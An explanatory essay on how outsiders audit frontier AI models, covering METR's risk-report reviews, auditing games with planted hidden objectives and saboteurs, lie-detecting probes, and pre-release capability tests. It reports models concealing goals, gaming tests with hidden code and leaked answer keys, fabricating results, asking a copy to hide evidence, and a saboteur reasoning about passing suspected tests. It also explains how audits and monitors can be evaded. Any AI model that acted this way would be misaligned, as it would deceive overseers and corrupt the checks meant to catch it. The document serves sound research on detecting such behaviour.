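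Outside evaluators' reports have gaps too. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) found that evaluation reports lacked context, such as who did the testing and on what terms. They scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders, on nine kinds of information, from 0 (none given) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which includes how the evaluators were chosen and paid.

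Only seven of the 20 reports specified the evaluators' access, computing resources or time. Three gave details of selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, mostly about the people hired to provide human scores for comparison rather than the core auditing team. No report stated what changes to the model would make its findings obsolete. The reports' scores measure disclosure rather than quality, so a report that explained why it had not been reviewed could still receive full marks for review.

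Details of access matter most when the result is reassuring. If auditors find no dangerous ability, that is fairly strong evidence that the model has none if they spent six weeks with an unfiltered version, but weak evidence if they spent three days with the public one.

Some later documents disclose more. METR's reviews describe the material Anthropic showed it, and its October 2026 review also states Anthropic's rights over the text. Anthropic's 2025 risk report marks each redaction where it occurs, and METR, which saw the full text, confirmed the marks were accurate. The August 2026 report has a section on ways its argument might fail, for example if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. But these are risk reports and reviews of them, so they don't show that developers now publish example questions or full testing conditions for their biology tests.

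### METR's review of the August 2026 risk report

A *risk report* goes further than a model report by setting out the developer's case that the risk from its models is acceptable. An auditor can ask whether each claim in that case is true and whether the conclusion follows from those claims.

In the August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from "very low" in February, as The Next Web notes. The argument consists of eight claims, which in outline are:

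1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should cause little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour across the board, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, and that Anthropic has missed, should cause little harm.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, or from unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts.
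6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from unknown misalignment across the board.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned is low.

The protections described in these claims probably don't fail independently, as with a model and its filter. To use made-up numbers, if there were a 5% chance that Anthropic had missed severe misalignment across the board and a 40% chance that the safeguards would fail, the combined risk would be 2% only if the two failures were independent. But a model that is good at acting covertly would be more likely both to pass the alignment tests that support claim 3 and to evade the monitoring that supports claims 5 and 6. So if claim 1 is wrong, several of the others become weaker too. Anthropic lists underestimating the model's covert abilities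 as one way its argument could fail.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept all its conclusions. The veto still matters because readers would not see a review that Anthropic had vetoed. METR had far more non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November.

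The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After reading examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

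Their reason matters because it may not hold for later models. A developer can reuse a good safeguard in its next model, but that model will probably be more capable. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, Anthropic will need better evidence for its future models even if nothing goes wrong with the current ones.

### METR's earlier reviews

METR saw more material for its first review, in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had argued that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low risk of autonomously taking harmful actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe. Besides the full report, METR read an internal review by Anthropic's stress-testing team and samples of data from Anthropic's alignment tests.

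The case rested on three main claims about Claude Opus 4: it was unreliable at long, complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable from one conversation to the next. METR agreed with the first claim and "mostly" agreed with the other two. Its main objection was that the model might reason towards a bad goal "instinctually", without this being obvious in the tests. METR considered that unlikely, partly because of the model's limited capabilities, and agreed that the overall risk was low.

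An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones because Anthropic had fixed many of the original issues, although METR also added some new ones. The fixes clarified the argument and supplied missing information, but they didn't make the model safer.

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It found several supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments, and was concerned that the model's awareness of being tested had made the alignment assessment less reliable. METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Auditors can't have that kind of evidence before release, because collecting it exposes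 the public to the risk the audit is meant to assess.

METR was more critical of a separate Anthropic document, the company's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the section, which covers the risk that AI could automate research, did not adequately support its conclusion. The section's finding about what the model could do relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on that evidence alone, but agreed because of evidence from outside the report (METR, 2026).

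In both of these reviews, and again in October 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion partly or mainly for reasons Anthropic had not emphasised. A reader who saw only that METR agreed would think Anthropic's argument was much stronger than METR thought it was.

### Where records stop

Records contain only what people wrote down or set a computer to log. If a biologist tells a colleague over lunch that the model's answers worry her, the auditor won't find this in the records unless one of them writes it up. The developer also decides what to log and how long to keep it. If it deletes the logs from its bioweapon filter after 30 days, an auditor who arrives in June can't use them to check whether the filter was running in March.

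Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that better reporting doesn't solve the problem of verifying what companies disclose. They point out that other fields deal with fraud through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action. Even an honest report may be selective, and thezvi argues that the value of Anthropic's August disclosures depends on whether the company left out anything worse.

A more basic problem, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test its policy requires and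 still not know whether the tests measured the right thing.

For the same reason, a careful process can produce an unsafe model. The developer in the bioweapon example might remove every paper on its list of dangerous pathogens from the training data, run all the tests it promised and give the committee the complete results. The auditor would find nothing wrong with the files, but the model could still have learned a relevant technique from papers about harmless bacteria, and the tests might have covered only the listed pathogens.

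In its March review, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 had misbehaved in some minor ways that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught, and it suspected there were other such behaviours nobody had yet detected. To find out how much an assessment like this can miss, researchers have to try its methods on a model they already know is flawed.

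## Experiments that test the auditors

If a team examines a new model for six weeks and finds nothing wrong, either the model has no serious flaw or the team missed one. Nobody can tell which, because there is no list of the model's real flaws to compare with the report. The team's track record doesn't answer the question, since it includes only the flaws the team found.

In an *auditing game*, one group of researchers trains a model to have a particular flaw and keeps the flaw secret, a second group audits the model, and the first group marks the result. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by sending staff through security with fake weapons. Because the organisers know what the flaws are, they can count the ones the auditors missed. If they include some sound models, they can also count false alarms. They can also give auditors different kinds of access, to see how much the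 access matters.

### The case against black-box audits

Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. In 2024, Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated and argued the opposite.

They argue that a black-box auditor finds only the problems that the auditor's prompts reveal. For example, a *backdoor* is a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour, and an auditor who never types the trigger won't see that behaviour. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem. A hiring model might score men and women equally on the auditor's sample of CVs but still use sex to decide between other candidates.

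With white-box access, auditors can also calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, and use the results to find an input that makes the model fail, which is faster than guessing. They can use interpretability tools to look for knowledge that doesn't appear in the model's answers, and fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that its training has suppressed. Outside-the-box access lets them trace problems to the training data and test whatever the developer's own tests left out.

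Casper and colleagues conclude that these kinds of access allow substantially more scrutiny, and that auditors should always disclose which kind they had. Much of their case is about what an auditor could do. More access can only expand those possibilities, but auditors who have it may not find more flaws in practice.

### One hidden objective and four teams

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere ran an auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to seek high scores from a *reward model*, the automated grader that developers use in training, even when high-scoring answers weren't what users wanted. For example, the language model recommended bottled water too often. The researchers also trained it to conceal this objective, so auditors couldn't discover it just by asking.

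Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, using interpretability tools and attacking the model with unusual prompts. Goyal, Cen and Ho report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send prompts did not.

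This result fits the argument of Casper and colleagues, but only one team had black-box access, and it might have failed because of bad luck or less skill. The training data was also unusually helpful, because the researchers had planted the objective partly by training the model on documents that described it. A team that searched the data could therefore come close to reading the answer. If a flaw arose by accident, there would probably be no such documents.

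People can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer the second time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents, models that use software tools to work through a task on their own. The agents can replay the game because they start each run with no memory of the previous one. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and often failed because it got stuck on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were again key to success. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they may do worse on models they weren't developed on.

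### Fifty-six flawed models

A test with one planted flaw can't show which auditing tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 flawed models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

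The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 example conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the behaviour had appeared. They then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method used only examples of the model not confessing, while the stricter one also penalised confessions. With 14 behaviours and four combinations of training for each, this produced 56 models.

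An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right. With only ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
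| Batches of prompts that make the model write the *user's* next message | 53.2% |
| Batches of answers whose first words are already written | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internals towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all push the model out of its usual role as the assistant. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. When the agent made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then checked how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

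Sheshadri and colleagues class these as black-box tools because they don't involve looking inside the model. But all three need more access than a chat window provides, so auditors couldn't use them if a developer offered only its public app.

The interpretability tools did less well. A *sparse autoencoder* splits a model's activations into many patterns, some of which match recognisable topics. An *activation oracle* is a second model trained to describe activations in words. *Steering* adds chosen numbers to the activations to shift the model's behaviour. The easiest models to audit had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On those models, these white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models with the stricter training they lowered it by nearly four percentage points.

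White-box tools were very helpful in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user mentioned a specific law. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs by chatting with the model. It succeeded in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, which showed patterns related to AI governance, and in 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

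The models that had learned from conversations and had the stricter training were the hardest to audit. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If real flaws resemble these, neither black-box tools nor the interpretability tools in AuditBench would find most of them. Auditors have also struggled to recognise models made to underperform on purpose.

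### Good tools that agents use badly

Before running the full experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained useful clues. Some tools did well on that check but didn't help the agent, a difference the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*.

One reason is that the agent often did not use its tools. In two thirds of the runs where it could give the model raw text to continue, it never did so. When it had to write its own text for this tool, its overall success rate was about the same as with chat alone. The 58.0% in the table came from a version in which another model wrote a varied batch of texts and returned all the results at once.

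Tools could also distract the agent. When it read Petri's summaries, it asked the model only about a third as many questions, and in half of those runs it used its questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. The summaries helped it notice that some models deferred to users who were wrong, which it found in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But it found a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 when it only chatted with the model. Another problem was that models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have.

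Even with good evidence, the agent had to think of the right explanation. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder gave the agent a strong hint, a pattern for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code and didn't discover the cheating.

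These results are evidence against assuming that white-box access makes an audit better. They don't refute Casper and colleagues, since an auditor with white-box access can still use every black-box tool, and a more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the model's internals. AuditBench also left out fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons to want a model's weights.

### Retraining a model to see what it already knows

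*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to audit a model by fine-tuning it. The researchers fine-tuned a model on blatant examples of a bad behaviour, but let the training change only a small random share of the weights. They expected a model that already had the behaviour somewhere to pick it up more easily than one that didn't, much as people relearn a forgotten language faster than they learn a new one.

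If the training can change too large a share of the weights, every model learns the behaviour, and if the share is too small, none does. Most of the useful settings were between 3% and 25%.

The researchers first tested the method on five pairs of small models, each with one flawed and one sound model. In one pair, the flawed model left out warnings about obvious dangers, but only if its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. Its partner always gave the warnings. The researchers attacked all ten models with ten kinds of prompt, and the flawed models showed flawed behaviour no more often than the sound ones. After the researchers fine-tuned 5% of the weights, the flawed model in every pair showed the behaviour more strongly than its partner. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the unmodified model, even though the fine-tuning examples were only related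 to the planted behaviours.

It also worked on two flaws that nobody had planted. An earlier search through a very large number of prompts had found some that made Qwen3.6-35B, an open model from Alibaba, claim to have run code it hadn't run. The same search found no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues fine-tuned 5% of the adjustable weights, the model reached 64% of the false-claim score it reached when they fine-tuned all of them. The figure was zero for the other two behaviours.

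This supports the view that auditors can learn things from fine-tuning that they would miss by prompting. But an auditor has to suspect a particular behaviour before collecting examples of it, and fine-tuning doesn't reveal when the model would behave that way. Kane and colleagues didn't measure how often the method misses a flaw or raises a false alarm, or compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. Auditors might not need the model's weights, since a developer could offer this kind of fine-tuning as an online service.

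### How much access, data and computing an audit needs

In most of these experiments, auditors either had a tool or didn't. Goyal and colleagues instead varied three resources by degrees: access to the model's internals, data (the number of queries or answers the auditor can use), and computing power. They replaced the auditor with a *probe*, a small neural network that predicts the answer to the audit's question from whatever the auditor can see. Computing power means the size of the probe.

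They trained probes for every combination of the three resources, with 64 runs of each, and tested them on cases that weren't in the training data. At the lowest level of access, the probe gets only the model's answer. At higher levels it gets the scores or probabilities behind the answer, and then the model's *hidden layers*, the successive stages of calculation between input and output. Access to these layers starts with the one nearest the output and moves back towards the input.

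**Fairness gaps.** The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups. If a lending model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, its fairness gap is 15 percentage points. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small yes-or-no models on artificial data, using 1,155 to train the probes and the rest to tune and test them. Each estimate used between four and 100 queries.

More access reduced the average error by only one to three percentage points. More queries reduced it by four to ten points, as long as the probe was fairly large, and a larger probe reduced it by two to ten. More queries help because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so an auditor mainly needs enough answers. If approval rates are near one half, an auditor who queries the model about 50 people in each group will typically be off by about eight points, and needs four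 times as many queries to halve that error. The effect of probe size may be partly a result of the experiment's design. With 100 queries, the probe had to process 5,450 numbers, and the smallest probes had only one unit in each layer.

**Manipulated answers.** In the second task, a dishonest developer answers a query about one person with the model's result for another. The researchers chose a substitute who was as similar as possible to the real person, but for whom the model made the opposite decision with about the same confidence. They trained 1,500 more small models and gave the probe up to 1,400 queries for each.

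They scored the probes by *AUROC*, the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen bad answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Probes that saw only the yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, however much data or computing power they had. Adding the raw score behind each answer raised AUROC by 0.08 on average, and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added 0.05. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, and a bigger probe rarely helped.

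The access an auditor needs here depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In an earlier version, the researchers chose the most similar person with the opposite decision, without matching the confidence. These people tended to be borderline cases, so the auditor could catch nearly every substitution from the raw scores alone.

The third task, detecting lies, used four open language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. Each model judged about 450 statements true or false several times, sometimes with instructions to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The probe was given the question and the reply but not the instructions, and was trained on 100 to 3,000 labelled replies.

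Access to hidden layers mattered most in this task, but one layer gave auditors nearly all the benefit. The layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 replies to learn from.

### Trading one resource for another

Goyal and colleagues draw *level curves* through combinations of resources that give equally good audits, just as a contour line on a map joins places at the same height.

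On Mistral, a probe that used 3,000 replies and a summary of the word probabilities scored 0.883. A probe that used one hidden layer scored 0.884 with only 180 replies, so access to the layer made up for having about 2,800 fewer replies. If the developer refuses to share the layer, the auditor can compensate by collecting more replies, though someone has to establish which of them are lies.

The exchange rate was very different for other models. These are the average scores for the largest probe:

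| Model | 3,000 replies, word probabilities | 100 replies, one hidden layer | 3,000 replies, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

On Gemma, 3,000 replies without the layer were about as good as 100 with it, but on Llama and Qwen even 3,000 didn't make up for the missing layer. In the manipulation task, no amount of data could replace access for a probe given only yes-or-no answers. In the fairness task, the auditor had little reason to ask for access. Goyal and colleagues therefore want audit rules to specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit. Because the four language models differ so much, a rule based on tests of one model could require too little for another.

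More access could also make a probe worse. The researchers tested the probes trained on instructed lies on other kinds of lies, without retraining. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new tests, a user announced a harmful purpose and asked a multiple-choice question, and the model lied in its answer. The Llama probes scored 0.57 on this test with access to word probabilities, but 0.49, no better than chance, with access to every hidden layer. For probes with access to hidden layers, more training data also lowered the average score on new kinds of lies.

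A plausible reason is that the probes had learned to recognise a model that had been told to lie, rather than lying in general. An auditor looking for deception in a new model doesn't know which kind to expect, so the 0.67 is probably a better guide than the 0.99. Other methods might do more with the same resources, so 0.67 isn't an upper limit.

### Counting false alarms

A detector that catches most lies can still be of little use if lies are rare. A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 might catch 95% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest replies. If one reply in a thousand is a lie, it would catch 950 of the 1,000 lies in a million replies but also flag 49,950 honest replies, so about 98% of its alarms would be false.

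Auditors can also flag a model that has nothing wrong with it, which could delay a safe release or lead the developer to ignore them. AuditBench can't measure how often this happens, because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour and the agent knows there is something to find. An agent that reported flattery in every model would get credit on the models that flatter and lose nothing on the others.

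In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether an auditor could tell saboteurs from sound models. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two versions without this training. Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the other two.

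Petri's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations, many of which showed some milder misbehaviour, hid that evidence. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the worst scores. The summaries would have been enough if the saboteurs had been compared with the public version of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved less than even the two benign models.

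Five models are too few to establish an error rate. The auditors cleared both sound models and caught all three saboteurs, but by the reasoning behind the rule of three, their false-alarm rate could still be as high as 78% and their miss rate as high as 63%. The game was also fairly easy, because the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

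Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internals, while a flaw that develops over months of ordinary training may be spread more widely. The agent in AuditBench also knew that each model had one main hidden behaviour. Real auditors don't know whether there is anything to find, and a model may have dozens of minor faults that distract them from a serious one.

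But planted flaws can also be harder to find. The researchers trained the AuditBench models to resist questioning, whereas many natural flaws, such as flattery, are visible in ordinary conversation. Without knowing how hard real flaws are to find, nobody can tell from a 58% success rate in a game how likely an audit of a new model is to succeed. The games are better for comparing auditing methods, though the ranking can depend on how the researchers planted the flaw.

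Another problem is that some of the models are very small. Those in the fairness and manipulation tasks take five numbers as input and have fewer than 900 weights each, while the largest language model in the lie-detection task has about 72 billion. An auditor plausibly needs many answers to estimate an average, whatever the model's size. It is much less certain that the first hidden layer of a large language model would expose a substituted answer, as it did in these small networks.

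A capable model might also recognise an audit and behave well until it is over. Realistic tests should make audits harder to recognise, and outside-the-box access helps auditors build such tests. When Anthropic gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to build its tests from, the tests' score on a measure of realism rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models' rate of cheating on the tasks didn't change significantly.

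None of the saboteurs in Treutlein and colleagues' game had been trained to recognise tests. When an employee in a simulated conversation ordered one of them to release another AI model without authorisation, it still noted in its written reasoning that this might be a test, and that refusing could build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later. It refused. The auditor could tell that the refusal wasn't reassuring only because the saboteur had also written that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

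## Tests of real models before release

Outside an auditing game, nobody knows what testers should find, so readers have to judge a result by how the testers reached it. METR's 2026 tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 show how much a test's terms and methods can matter.

### What the developer supplies

Outsiders can't test an unreleased model unless its developer agrees. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that it was the first model Anthropic released without giving it to the institute. METR did get to test it. METR says in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts free access and usage from developers, but no payment.

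METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual refusals and filters. METR accessed both through an *API*, an interface that lets software send requests to a model. An auditor in the bioweapon case would want both versions, to check whether a user could get help from the public one and whether the model could help at all with its safeguards removed.

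OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The company sent METR a guide to setting up Codex, its coding tool, and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire. This is more than ordinary black-box access, but testers can't inspect a model's weights through an API. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, AISI also asked for permission to fine-tune the models it tests.

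METR (2026) had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks, but its report doesn't state how many days the testing took. AISI estimated that a round of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. Tests with some manual work also take one to two weeks, and the most thorough tests, with full expert red-teaming, can take several weeks. Ten business days is therefore probably too short for tests of that last kind. To save time, AISI designs its tests and drafts its report before it receives the model. This also makes it harder for testers to choose a convenient measure after seeing the results.

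In its narrow test of Opus 5.5, METR tried to assess whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR did not assess the model's alignment or try to verify that Anthropic had complied with its own safety thresholds.

### Scoring a model that cheats

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *50% time horizon*, the length of software task that the model should complete half the time. A task's length is the time a person would need to do it. METR runs a model on tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results. In a simple version, the chance of success on a task of *t* hours is 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*a* − *b* ln *t*)</sup>), and the testers choose *a* and *b* to fit the data. The chance is one half when *a* = *b* ln *t*, so the horizon is e<sup>*a*/*b*</sup> hours. For a strong model, the estimate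 depends heavily on the longest tasks, because the curve doesn't fall to one half on shorter ones.

METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR treats such attempts:

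| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

The interval in the second row runs from under two working days to more than five working years.

None of these treatments is clearly right. If METR counts cheating as failure, which is its standard rule, it may underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly but took an easier route. If it counts cheating as success, it credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding the answer key is also a skill that a company's security team would want to know about. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports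 that cheating also affected the estimate for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, whose horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR removed successes that came from cheating.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. The conclusion may well be right, but METR inferred it from the long-term trend in AI capabilities and from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, rather than measuring it.

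Evaluators are running out of tasks hard enough to find the limits of new models. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. To assess Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores and an interview with a staff member. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, says that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

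OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results, as R&D World notes. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported this misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. But METR accepts that if a later model misbehaves much less, it may have either become better behaved or learned to hide its misbehaviour. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR thinks a traditional pre-release test can't settle whether a model is hiding misbehaviour, because the testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

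### Who approves the text

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood informally that the teams were checking for confidential information, and it did not change the report's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

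Anthropic had a more direct role in the text on Opus 5.5. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final version. The text appeared in Anthropic's system card on 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released the model. Readers can't tell from the final text what, if anything, Anthropic changed.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing the company's researchers, and that AI has not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of development. It describes external testing as "consistent with this determination", which is weaker than saying that outsiders confirmed it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions METR's testing immediately before praising the model's results on Anthropic's own alignment test, so a reader could easily think METR ran both.

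Published results can also be out of date. On 9 November, METR (2026) published observations it had made on 23 September using an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2. By the time it published them, METR had completed a broader assessment of Anthropic with much more internal information, and it directed readers to that assessment instead.

### Reading the scope of a result

AISI tests hacking ability with *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model must break into without human help. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI built a weak path for models to find into its earlier ranges, but not into this one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

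GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. But these results don't mean that anyone with a subscription can now break into a hospital's systems.

AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to hacking requests in public use. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI was also testing a pre-release version, from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI says it then launched the model with tighter safeguards. So the test shows what the model can do, but not how hard it would be for a member of the public to get it to do the same.

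Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security staff watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the test therefore can't show whether the model would avoid detection or keep its access to a defended network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours, which might give a real security team time to notice the attack.

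A mistake in AISI's setup also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. They had no login credentials, but they started in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. The result is therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. AISI plans to test the two separately.

The real danger could also be greater than the result suggests. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", and GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or better prompts. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. This could make an attack easier, because there is less to search through, or harder, because there are fewer ways in.

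Even with these qualifications, the result is alarming. Both models could devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened network when given only a general goal. That is one of OpenAI's criteria for its "Critical" cybersecurity rating, and AISI says its findings support the rating for both models.

The five hours in the headline of Constantin's article is the time for GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long and cost $168.

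### Why a score can be too low

A test score depends on both the model and the software around it, which testers call a *harness*. The harness gives the model tools, keeps track of earlier steps, and may let it retry after a failure. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges when the harness condensed earlier parts of a long session and kept the important details. A tester whose harness lacked this feature would have underestimated the model.

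A model's score also depends on how many tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes) it is allowed to use. When AISI raised the limit on one cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest limit. The score at 10 million tokens, though accurate for that budget, understated what the model could do.

An attack with a low success rate can still be a serious danger. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a success is *c*/*p*. For example, a criminal gang could expect to spend $800 per success on an attack that works 5% of the time and costs $40 per attempt. OpenAI recommends that testers report this cost alongside the success rate.

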